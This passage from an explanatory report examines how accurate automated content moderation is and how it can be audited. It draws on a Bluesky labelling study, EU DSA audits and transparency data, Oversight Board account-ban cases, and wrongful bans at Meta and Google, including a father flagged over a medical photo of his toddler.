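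The researchers used the delay between post and label to infer whether software or a person had applied the label, because the data don't record this. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn", 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant". Software must have applied most of the fast labels, and Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the "rude" and "intolerant" ones. The delays include time in the queue, so a moderator may have looked at a post for only a few seconds after it had waited a week.

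To estimate precision, two of the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 83.7% harmful. Their sample contained about 111 posts from each of nine labels, although "porn" alone accounts for about 70% of the labels in these categories. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky used each label raises the estimated precision to about 95%.

The researchers agreed with 90% of the labels that software mostly applies, 76% of those that rely more on people, and only 51% of the "rude" labels. The software mostly deals with explicit pictures, while Bluesky's moderators deal with insults and threats, so these figures don't show that the software is better than the moderators. The researchers also saw each post without the conversation around it, much as Jonas's first reviewer did, so some of the labels they disagreed with may have been correct. They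 agreed with 91% of the labels on posts that started a conversation, but only 72% of those on replies.

To estimate recall, the researchers judged another 1,000 randomly chosen posts. They found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. Bluesky had labelled six of the ten harmful posts in categories that software handles, but none of the 17 in categories that depend on people. This is probably because moderators mostly see what users report, and nobody had reported these posts.

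In a further test, the researchers looked for unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones. They ran 336 of these through a public version of Bluesky's rules and judged the 289 that the rules didn't flag, finding 36 harmful. In 22 of the 36, the classifier had detected a relevant feature but its score was below the threshold. In the other 14, it had detected something for which Bluesky had no rule. Employees could correct these misses by lowering a threshold or adding a rule, though either change could flag more innocent posts.

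The study covers labels on posts, so it can't show how often Bluesky bans the wrong person. Its estimates also depend on the researchers' judgement of what is harmful. But unlike the EU reports, it includes a sample of ordinary posts that people outside the company have read.

### Reviewers, languages and time

Services must report how many moderators they have for each EU language. A moderator who speaks three languages may count three times, so adding up the figures for each language exaggerates the size of the team. At Meta, all moderators count as proficient in English, but only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also deal with content from outside the EU.

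Moderation in small languages can depend on very few people. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian, and none for Maltese or Irish. If two of the Estonian moderators were on holiday at once, that team would be a third smaller.

The Slovak group digiQ complained to Appeals Centre Europe about hateful posts, mostly in Slovak, that platforms had left up. In 84% of the cases it could review, the centre found that the post broke the platform's rules. This isn't an error rate for Slovak content, because digiQ chose the posts. The platforms may have left the posts up because of weak software, too few Slovak-speaking reviewers, or both.

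The number of moderators is also a poor measure of how long they spend on a case. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators for the EU, according to Social Media Today. Dividing the remaining 6 million removals among them gives about 13 per person per working day. This understates their workload because it excludes the posts they review but leave up, and their work on reports and appeals.

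Field research suggests a much faster pace. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on Sarah Roberts's studies of commercial moderators, many of whom work for contractors in lower-wage countries. These moderators typically review hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision, and must memorise complicated rules that often change. The Snapchat moderators in the earlier experiment took about 18 seconds per short text post. At that speed, a reviewer would hardly have time to open the website of Jonas's club, let alone write to him.

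Blackwell also held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, from part-time moderators to vice presidents. The participants agreed that good moderation considers context and applies rules consistently. Blackwell concludes that companies fail to do this partly because they invest too little in safety and rely on exploitative working conditions. The participants can't represent the whole profession, but their first-hand accounts are rare because companies use strict confidentiality agreements and staff fear for their jobs.

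It is even harder to find out whether moderators can overrule the software. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for its EU report, follows the new template, which has separate files for appeals, automated tools and staff, but none for quotas, time per case or overrides. A service could therefore discourage overrides, as some of the Polish jobcentre managers did, or halve the time per case, and still report the same number of moderators.

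TikTok and Meta both have fewer EU moderators than before. TikTok has 3,738, which is 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in the first half of 2024, although it added 64 in the latest half-year. Social Media Today reports that Meta's total fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one. The site suggests that this cut may be part of Meta's move towards AI, and Meta had earlier outlined plans to replace moderation staff with AI systems.

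A company can also cut jobs by moving work to other countries, or report fewer by changing whom it counts, so these figures don't prove that software took over the lost jobs. Fewer moderators could even have more time per case if software reliably handled the easy ones. To find out, one would need to know how many cases still reach a person, how difficult they are and how many of the software's decisions moderators change.

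Meta also says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it will start using AI to help estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on its services. This could allow it to check far larger samples than people can read. But if that AI misses the same kinds of posts as the AI that removes content, the estimate will leave them out too.

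## Logs, sampling and independent audits

Services can also monitor their own software. An employee who tracks how often each detector flags people, and how often appeals succeed, may notice that an update has doubled the number of coaches flagged. She can see from totals like those in transparency reports that something has changed, but she needs records of individual decisions to find out why.

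### What an audit trail must contain

An audit trail is a set of records that lets other people reconstruct what a system and its reviewers did. For Jonas's ban, it would need at least these entries:

| Record | In Jonas's case | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | His messages, the link to the banned account and the tablet behind that link | Whether the facts were right and complete |
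| Model version | The versions of the grooming detector and the account-linking software | Whether the same version flagged other people wrongly |
| Score | 0.83, and how much each signal added | Which signal put him over the threshold |
| Threshold | 0.80, who set it and when | Whether the service followed its own rule |
| Reviewer | A staff code, what her screen showed and what she opened | Whether she had the relevant facts |
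| Time spent | The time from opening the case to deciding it | Whether she could have read the material |
| Reason | The rule, the messages she relied on and a short note | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
| Appeal result | The outcome, any new evidence and what staff corrected | Whether the service also deleted the false link |

The service has to save all this as it stood on the day of the ban, because nobody can reconstruct the decision a month later if the software overwrites the score with every new message. It also has to keep the old version itself, since the version number is of little use without it. If the old version still runs, an employee can enter Jonas's data again without the tablet. If the score then falls below 0.80, she knows that the link caused the flag.

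The log should show which messages a reviewer opened as well as how long she had the case open. A reviewer who decided after four seconds can't have read the conversation, but one who had the case open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or been away from her desk.

Users need a way to connect their complaint to these records. In a public comment on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a Facebook user writes that Meta permanently disabled his account without giving him a case number or other reference for the decision. This is his claim, not a finding by the Board. He asks Meta to record what triggered a ban, whether a model or a rule was responsible, whether a person reviewed it, and why it had to be permanent. These requests are sensible whether or not his own ban was justified.

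Outside auditors can use the same records to examine the reviewers. The EDPS wants them to check how heavily reviewers depend on the software, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their workplace encourages them to disagree. It mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were thinking for themselves. An auditor could learn more if each officer recorded their own assessment before seeing the software's.

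### How many decisions to check

No service can carefully recheck every decision, so it has to take a sample. In the invented service that handles a billion items a day, 14% of flags at the high threshold were wrong. Suppose auditors want to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points. The number of randomly chosen flags they need is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *p* is the share they expect to be wrong, *e* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.14 and *e* = 0.02, the answer is about 1,160, so 1,200 flags are enough. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours of work. The answer barely depends on the total number of flags, so a service with ten times as many could use the same sample size.

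The auditors do need more context than the original reviewers had, or they will count Jonas's flag as correct too.

A sample of 1,200 is also too small to estimate error rates precisely for small groups. If 2% of flags concern coaches, the sample will contain about 24 of them. If their error rate is also around 14%, the margin of error for coaches will be about 14 percentage points. Auditors who suspect that the software treats coaches unfairly therefore have to draw extra cases from that group.

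False negatives are much harder to measure. At the low threshold, the invented service missed 10,000 violations among roughly a billion unflagged items, or 1 in 100,000. To expect to find 100 misses, auditors would have to read about 10 million randomly chosen items, nearly all of them innocent messages. At one minute per item, that would take about 167,000 hours, and the estimate could easily be 20% too high or too low. The researchers who checked Bluesky could use a sample of only 1,000 random posts because almost 3% of them were harmful.

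A small random sample can be badly misleading when misses are this rare. A sample of 1,200 unflagged items would contain no misses 99% of the time. But auditors who find none can be 95% confident only that the true share of misses is below about 3/1,200, or 0.25%, which would still allow for 2.5 million missed violations a day.

Auditors can do better by oversampling items with high scores. Suppose the million unflagged items closest to the threshold contain 6,000 of the 10,000 misses. A random sample of 10,000 of these items would turn up about 60 misses and take 167 hours to review. To estimate the number of misses in the whole group, the auditors multiply its size by the share of misses in the sample:

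1,000,000 × 60 / 10,000 = 6,000.

They can't apply the same share to the other 998 million items, where only 1 in 250,000 is a miss. A sample of another 10,000 from those items would probably contain no misses. Oversampling therefore finds violations that the software nearly caught, but not those it failed to recognise at all.

Auditors can use planted cases to estimate how many violations the software misses. Child-protection specialists could write 500 realistic grooming conversations, and the auditors could run them through the detector. If it flagged 450, they could estimate that it catches 90% of such conversations, give or take 3 percentage points. Real abusers may write differently, so the specialists should keep updating the conversations with new tactics from user reports.

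Sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have affected someone, as the EDPS points out, and people whose cases aren't sampled may not benefit. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's output is uncertain, and using the results to improve the system.

### Who audits the largest platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor recommends improvements, and the company must publish a reply explaining what it will do about them.

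Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, writes that financial auditing heavily influenced the firms' approach. When they assessed how platforms manage risks to society, they mostly checked whether the right procedures and documents existed.

An Article 37 audit is supposed to establish whether a company complies with the DSA, not whether its software classifies users correctly. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) quotes EY's audit of YouTube, in which the firm declines to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". He found similar statements in audits by KPMG and Deloitte. A platform can therefore pass its audit even if nobody has measured how many innocent people its classifiers flag.

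The auditors also let companies define many of the standards. For Facebook, EY used the law's wording as its test and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. Holznagel reports that Meta interprets "without undue delay" in the rule on handling complaints as 72 hours. EY was therefore holding Meta to a deadline that Meta had chosen, though 72 hours seems reasonable.

Auditors may also tolerate some errors. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY's threshold for several obligations required a control to work for at least 95% of the period, with an error rate of no more than 5%. A service that answered 40,000 of a million complaints (4%) too late could pass such a test unless the auditor considered the failures serious for another reason.

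### What auditors found about complaints

According to Holznagel, EY's 2024 audit of Facebook drew no conclusion on 14 provisions that overlapped with the Commission's investigations, including the appeals rules that require complaint systems to be effective and easy to use. EY argued that the Commission might have significant evidence against Meta that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a provision for this reason, and thinks an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

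Meta (2024) replied that three findings concerned information missing from its transparency report, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation, and that it is working on solutions. Better statistics are useful, but they don't help users who have no room to explain their case on the appeal form.

X's second audit, BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), does cover complaints. It runs from August 2024 to June 2025 and gives X a positive conclusion on every complaint-handling rule, including the one that requires human supervision of the decisions. BDO asked X about its process, inspected material from the complaint system and concluded that an appropriately qualified employee had made each decision.

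The public version hides what BDO inspected for this test, so readers can't tell how many complaints BDO checked. BDO also doesn't say what made the employees qualified or how long they spent on each case. Its conclusion is evidence that X assigned people to complaints, but only weak evidence that those people examined them properly.

Auditors can reach a favourable conclusion without examining any cases. BDO found that X had no out-of-court disputes during the period, so it examined only the design of X's procedures and rated them "positive with comments". It did the same for the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is hard to believe that X had no such users in ten months, though it may have suspended them under its own terms instead.

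BDO also found no fault with how X submits statements of reasons to the Transparency Database. Yet in the six months after the audit period, X submitted no statements about the millions of actions it took on its own initiative. BDO may have been right about the audit period, but its conclusion did not guarantee that X would keep submitting statements afterward.

The overall opinion on X was still negative, because BDO didn't assess ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. X (2025) replied that it lists no measures because BDO recommended none, and that it has processes for the provisions under investigation.

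Google's services all received negative opinions too, for different reasons. Google says EY found compliance with 331 of the 352 obligations it audited across five services, and that Google had already fixed 18 of the 21 failures. Google objects that one minor failure can make the whole opinion negative. The objection is fair, since one of the failures at Google Maps was that a set of terms wasn't available in all 24 official EU languages. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how a service treats people who appeal.

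The conclusions on individual rules are more useful. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round. On telling users the outcome of a complaint without undue delay, the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 24%. On human supervision of complaints, 90% were positive and none were negative. KPMG audits platforms, so it has an interest in making audits look worthwhile, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

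Platforms may actually be better at assigning staff than at answering on time, but late answers are also easier to detect. Auditors can identify one by comparing two dates, whereas they would have to reopen the case to find out whether an employee had thought about it.

According to KPMG, some auditors also criticised the figures on automation, noting that some transparency reports lacked error rates for automated tools or didn't match the company's internal data. Access to internal data is an advantage of audits, because outsiders can compare only what a company has published.

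Auditors also criticised slow reports to the police about threats to life, and recommended that platforms automate the detection and escalation of such threats. Faster reports may save lives, but if a platform removes manual checks to speed them up, it could report a joke between friends because no one reviewed it first.

### Data access and the Commission's investigations

Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers obtain platforms' data without relying on a paid auditor. Researchers have to belong to a recognised research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. A researcher investigating wrongful bans would therefore have to show that the bans threaten, for example, fundamental rights on a large scale. Researchers may have to use a secure processing environment to work with sensitive data.

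Tessa and colleagues describe how researchers could use this access to check the Transparency Database. The researchers would obtain all the posts a platform had moderated in a given period, reconstruct the statement of reasons for each one and compare it with what the platform had submitted. This could expose missing or misleading statements, provided the platform handed over complete data. Tessa and colleagues suggest using AI to classify the posts, but the AI would make errors too, so people would need to check a sample of the mismatches.

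BDO found that X had received no requests from approved researchers under these provisions by June 2025. That isn't surprising, since the procedure is still new. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* confirms that the Commission adopted the detailed rules only in 2025.

Researchers also have a right to publicly accessible data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give them adequate access, according to its press release. The TikTok investigation was still open in December, when the Commission accepted the company's commitments on advertising transparency, a separate issue (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

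The Commission issued its preliminary finding about Meta's appeals on the same day. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that users had difficulty giving their reasons or supporting evidence. Marta had the same problem in the weak process, where she could only press "Disagree". The Irish regulator passed on dozens of complaints from users. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, Commission officials spoke of hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms and gave the example of people who struggled to appeal after Facebook blocked a page. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals and data-access tools.

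The Commission was therefore examining the same appeal rules that EY had left out of its Facebook audit. If EY had tested the form, Meta could have learned of the problem from its auditor a year earlier.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for poor transparency, Albert reports. The investigation, which began in 2023, also covered researchers' access to public data. By KPMG's count, the Commission had started 15 DSA investigations by January 2026 and concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

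### Auditors who depend on their clients

A company that pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed provisions that were under investigation and reached negative conclusions about how X managed risks. Albert recounts that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to draw conclusions about provisions under investigation.

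X was free to change auditors, and Laux's principles include rotating them. But rotation doesn't make auditors independent if the platform being audited chooses the replacement. Platforms could instead pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire the auditors.

Regulators' own access to data partly addresses auditors' conflict of interest, because the platform isn't the regulators' client. Regulators can check an auditor's conclusions against the platform's internal records and fine the company. But they handle few cases at a time and take years to finish them, so they can't replace annual audits.

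The problem of checklists is easier to solve, because the EU's audit rules set only minimum tests and auditors may do more. Holznagel would have liked them to use test accounts and send platforms large numbers of reports, as evaluators did under an earlier German law on illegal content.

Between April 2024 and July 2025, the German non-profit HateAid tested very large platforms from the outside by reporting illegal content, complaining about the platforms' decisions and taking disputes to outside bodies. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes "serious deficiencies" in how the platforms apply the rules. HateAid chose its own cases, and it tested how platforms treat people who report content, not people who lose accounts. An auditor with access to the logs could draw 1,200 closed appeals at random, have specialists decide them again with the full context and publish how often the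 specialists disagreed with the platform.

### When the log becomes surveillance

The log that can clear Jonas also reveals a lot about him and the children he coaches, and it may preserve messages he has deleted. A hacker or a curious employee could misuse it, and the police could ask for it in an unrelated case. It also tracks the reviewers, and a manager could easily turn the record of their time into a quota.

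Retention limits reduce these risks, but they have to leave enough time for appeals. Users of online platforms in the EU have at least six months to complain, and an outside body may then take up to 180 days to decide. If a service deleted its records after six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs from high-risk systems, it could lose the evidence on the last day Jonas could complain. Keeping ban records for about a year, or until any dispute ends, would make more sense. For items the software never flagged, the service could draw its audit sample within days and delete the other log entries.

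Auditors can often work with pseudonymised cases, in which codes replace names. But a conversation can still identify people without their names, and removing more details can defeat the purpose of the audit. If the service removes the name of the swimming club to protect Jonas, auditors cannot see the fact that clears him. They therefore need the full text in some cases, preferably in a secure environment that records what they open.

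The service could analyze bans in aggregate without anyone reading messages. It could count how many bans relied on a shared device and compare their reversal rate with that of other bans. If 40% of those appeals succeeded and only 10% of the others did, the software's treatment of shared devices would deserve a closer look. The difference wouldn't prove that the software was at fault, because users in the two groups might appeal for different reasons.

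A service could start with such counts, read pseudonymised cases where the counts look unusual, and open full conversations only where the answer is still unclear. An auditor might then read a few hundred private conversations instead of several thousand.

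## Case reports: account bans and child-abuse reports

Outsiders almost never see the records behind a particular ban, so the public learns about individual bans mostly from users, journalists and regulators. One exception is a 2026 decision by Meta's Oversight Board, which had access to Meta's answers about an account and agreed that Meta was right to close it.

### An upheld ban and two missed threats

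On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account. Meta had disabled the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta itself referred the case to the Board.

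Meta didn't review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they twice passed her complaints to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed only the sexual accusation. The second time, it found the threats and closed the account. The Board upheld the ban but pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The main failure in this case was therefore a false negative. People at Meta could recognise the threats once they looked at them, but they looked only after a well-connected victim had complained twice. The Board suspects that vague guidance contributed. When reviewers decide whether an account is dangerous enough to close after a single violation, they consider broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

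The Board also argues that the delay was unfair to the account holder, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change. This is less convincing, since the Board found that he hadn't responded to repeated warnings. Its criticism of the penalties is stronger. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from livestreaming. He could still publish ordinary posts, which is where he made the threats. The Board suggests a temporary read-only mode instead, in which users keep their accounts but can't post.

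Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same man. Two of them had posted about the journalist too, but the Board mentions no violation by the rest, and it doesn't explain how Meta traced them to him. If Meta relied on something like the tablet in Jonas's case, it could have mistakenly disabled an unrelated person's account. The Board reviewed only the main account, so its approval of the ban doesn't extend to those links.

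### What the Board found and what commenters claimed

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. They came largely from people who had lost accounts, many of whom said that no human had been involved in the ban or the appeal. The Board didn't investigate the commenters' bans, and it summarised their claims separately from its findings and described the experiences as anecdotal.

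| Subject | What the Board found | What commenters claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Meta's staff reviewed the threats too late | Software seemed to decide both bans and appeals |
| Rules and reasons | Meta's rules are scattered and partly contradictory | They got no explanation, or a wrong one |
| Penalties | Instagram has nothing between a livestreaming ban and permanent closure | Other people posted worse things and kept their accounts |
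| Appeals | No finding on any commenter's appeal | They couldn't appeal, or lost within moments |

The finding about contradictory rules is easy to verify. Meta says on one page that users may be blocked from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that this may happen after ten strikes.

News reports often mix up the two columns. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* correctly attributes the claim about missing human oversight to commenters. But Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* says the Board called the number of disabled accounts "staggering" and many cases "inexplicable". One Board member, McConnell, used those words in his opinion piece *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. He also wrote of "systematic unfairness", which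 FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) presents as a finding of the whole Board.

McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. He adds that many of these closures are entirely legitimate, and the total presumably includes enormous numbers of fake accounts. The total doesn't measure how many real users Meta bans by mistake.

The commenters may still be right about automation. One of them writes in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that an appeal feels like "a second automated step", but admits that they can't verify other people's reports. If Meta rejects an appeal within minutes, either software decided it or a person barely looked at it. The user can't tell which, but in both cases probably no one carefully considered their explanation.

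### The Board's principles and Meta's response

Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms instead of making formal recommendations. Many repeat the elements of a fair appeal, such as specific reasons and a chance to explain. The Board also wants platforms to publish how many strikes lead to each penalty, and to tell users whether a government asked for their ban and what part automation played.

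The Board is more cautious on human review than many of the commenters. It says an appeal isn't effective if the same automated process runs again on the same inputs, and it wants platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially when one violation is enough for a permanent ban. It doesn't define an edge case. If software selects the difficult cases, human reviewers may never see the mistakes it makes with the most confidence.

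The Board also wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This could have helped the journalist, whose harasser kept posting on other companies' services. But someone whom one platform wrongly marks as dangerous might then lose accounts on several. The Board also asks platforms to share good practice on telling credible threats from rhetoric, which would reduce this risk.

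Its last principle is that platforms should publish how many accounts they disable under each single-violation rule, how many closures followed a government request and how many they referred to the police. The list doesn't include how many bans platforms reversed or found to be wrong when they checked a sample, so a platform could publish every figure without revealing how often it bans innocent people.

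Meta's response to these principles is unclear, since it had no formal recommendations to accept or reject. Denver7 quotes Meta as saying that having different people review more appeals would be an "increased operational burden", but that reply probably concerns recommendations from earlier cases. Meta didn't answer questions from RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, about whether it would adopt the Board's proposals, according to the RNZ story in FutureFive.

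McConnell credits Meta with doing more than most of its competitors. Earlier in 2026, Meta launched an AI assistant that can explain why the company removed a user's content and what the appeal options are. Brittany Watson-Smith, who founded a group that campaigns for banned users, told Denver7 that the assistant gave her a link that didn't work and then sent her back to the assistant.

Later cases show that Meta does sometimes have a person review its decisions. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised an enforcement error against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement. The account wasn't in Meta's cross-check programme, which can guarantee human review before Meta acts against designated accounts. The co-chairs also said that expert reviewers should have seen a case in which Meta wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts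 of Brazil's president. Cross-check is a sensible way to protect important political accounts, but it doesn't protect users without designated accounts, such as a little-known wedding photographer.

Human review does not guarantee a considered decision either. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a second case about a disabled account. Two users had reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke the rules. Meta removed the picture and disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. The account's name also contained a racial slur, so the ban may well have been right. Meta referred the case because it finds it difficult to tell from a profile what someone intends to do with an account. The Board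 has yet to decide.

### Users who say Meta banned them by mistake

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she couldn't request another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her case from the *New York Times*.

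The accusations can be much more serious than fraud. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. Denver7 had reported a similar accusation in 2025 against David Martinelli, a business owner in Denver, who also denied it.

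Hacked accounts are a special problem for reviewers. Lauren Anderson told Denver7 that someone had logged into her Facebook account from New York, Texas and London while she was in Denver. When she and her husband downloaded her data, they found signs that the intruder had uploaded illegal images. If so, the software could have flagged the images correctly while Meta held the wrong person responsible. A reviewer who looked only at the images would have confirmed the flag, and would have needed the login records to see that Anderson was probably a victim.

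Other cases suggest that the systems misclassify harmless content. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in New Zealand, lost his account under a rule against exploiting people for profit, such as through sex trafficking or forced labour. According to FutureFive, he had posted earlier that day that he was looking for a paid babysitter. He believes this caused the ban, but Meta hasn't confirmed it. The company kept charging him for advertisements he could no longer pause, a total of $1,319.39 since May. He paid $72 for a subscription that let him contact a human agent, and says he was blocked after raising the matter five times.

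Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in the same country, waited nine months to learn that a video or picture of her toddler running around at the beach had triggered her ban. Unlike McDowall, she got her accounts back, about two days after her member of parliament told her he had heard nothing from Meta. She doesn't know which of her many attempts worked.

Rodney recovered her accounts after a newspaper stepped in, and the threatened journalist needed friends at Meta to have the threats removed. Although they were on opposite sides of moderation, both depended on reaching someone through an unofficial route. This suggests that the official routes work poorly, though the cases can't show how many people use them successfully.

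TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* describes how Jasmine Ault lost accounts with 20 years of photos and contacts. She says that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken, and that she could reach only chatbots, even after paying for faster service.

Meta rejects the claim that AI is making things worse. A spokesman told the *New York Times* that the company's new tools catch 10% more violations than human staff and make 13% fewer mistakes. He also said that older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. According to Constantin, Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more control over bans and appeals, and later laid off thousands of people, including some who did this work.

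If the spokesman is right about the older tools, those five cases are poor evidence against Meta's newest AI. They are still evidence about automated moderation, since the older tools are software too. The claim of 13% fewer mistakes is hard to interpret without knowing how Meta counted them. If the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but made 20% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise by about 4%.

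### Why complaints can't show how often bans are wrong

These cases show how a ban can go wrong: a hacker uses the account, software or a reviewer misses the context, the notice is too vague, or the appeal repeats the original decision. An employee could use each case to look for similar errors. But the cases don't show what share of bans are mistaken, because people who believe Meta treated them unfairly are far more likely to contact a journalist than people who know they broke the rules. Journalists also usually hear only one side, and some of the people who complain may be guilty.

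Complaint totals have the same weakness. A petition against wrongful bans had almost 67,000 signatures by October 2026, but anyone can sign it. New Zealand's business ministry set up an inbox for small businesses that Meta had suspended and forwarded 457 matters to the company, but these came from only about 192 people and businesses. The ministry doesn't know how many of them got their accounts back.

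The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) began working with Meta on account recovery in February 2025. Meta told the office that only a low proportion of disabled accounts were mistakes, and that it tells every banned user in Canada which rule they broke and how it made the decision. Complaints kept increasing, so the commissioner opened an investigation in April 2026. It covered whether users could access their data and challenge the accuracy of the information behind a suspension.

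Meta then signed a compliance letter, which the commissioner published on 3 December. The letter followed 60 complaints from people who were locked out, according to CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026). Meta has six months to make appeals easier to find and to limit the personal information it asks for to what an appeal requires. The commissioner has suspended the investigation and can resume it if Meta breaks its promises. The letter is neither an admission by Meta nor a finding against it, so it doesn't settle whether Meta was right about its error rate.

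Even if Meta is right that mistakes are rare, it closes so many accounts that a large number of people could still have a legitimate complaint.

### Google and the father's medical photo

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (Kashmir Hill, *New York Times*, August 2022) describes the best-known wrongful report of this kind. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, noticed that his son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically saved the photos to his Google account.

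Two days later, Google disabled the account. The photos were new, so they couldn't have matched a list of known abuse images. A classifier had flagged them, a human reviewer had confirmed the flag, and Google had reported Mark. Google later said that the reviewer hadn't seen a rash or redness in the photos. Google had also found an older video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember making the video but thought it probably showed an innocent family moment.

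Mark explained the infection in his appeal, and Google rejected it without giving a reason. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator couldn't reach Mark, who had lost his email address and phone number along with the account. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again. Google refused again and eventually told him that it was permanently deleting the account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, whom the police also cleared. He didn't get his account back either.

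The reviewer in Mark's case could have stopped the report but did not have the nurse's message. That is understandable at the first review, since an employee can't read a family's correspondence to check every picture. The result became much harder to defend once Mark had explained the photos and the police had cleared him. Google could reply that its own rules are broader than criminal law, but then it should have told him which rule he had broken.

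### Tips that investigators can't use

Unusable reports also take up police time. In February 2026, the court in New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta heard testimony that the company's reports were swamping investigators with tips they couldn't use. The *Guardian* reported on the testimony and the part AI may have played.

Investigators who work through these tips are the best judges of whether they are useful, but are less able to tell why Meta sent them. A useless tip could come from a classifier that misread a picture, a hurried reviewer, or an employee who knew the evidence was thin but reported it as a precaution. It could also concern a real crime but lack the information needed to find a suspect. The testimony is therefore good evidence that investigators had a problem, but much weaker evidence that AI caused it.

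A change in US law is another possible cause. The REPORT Act, which took effect in May 2024, requires services to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children as well as abuse material. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report, which is now $850,000 for the largest services. A company risks that fine if it deliberately withholds a report but loses very little by making an unnecessary one, so its lawyers will naturally prefer to report doubtful cases.

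The law probably increased the number of reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives them, counted about 187,000 reports of online enticement in 2023 and about 546,000 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect more grooming or better detection. Enticement reports tend to depend on the meaning of a conversation, which is harder to judge than a match with a known picture.

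Meta's reports can come from its matching tools, its AI models, or the former FBI investigators it employs to look into networks of abusers by hand. Finding out whether AI caused the useless tips would require comparing the share of useless tips from each method before and after May 2024, and recording whether an employee had viewed the material first. Employee review also matters to law enforcement because, in parts of the US, investigators may need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed.

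A service could improve its reports, without sending fewer of them, by stating which method found the material, whether a person had viewed it and why that person thought it was illegal. Investigators could then start with the most urgent reports without first opening them all.

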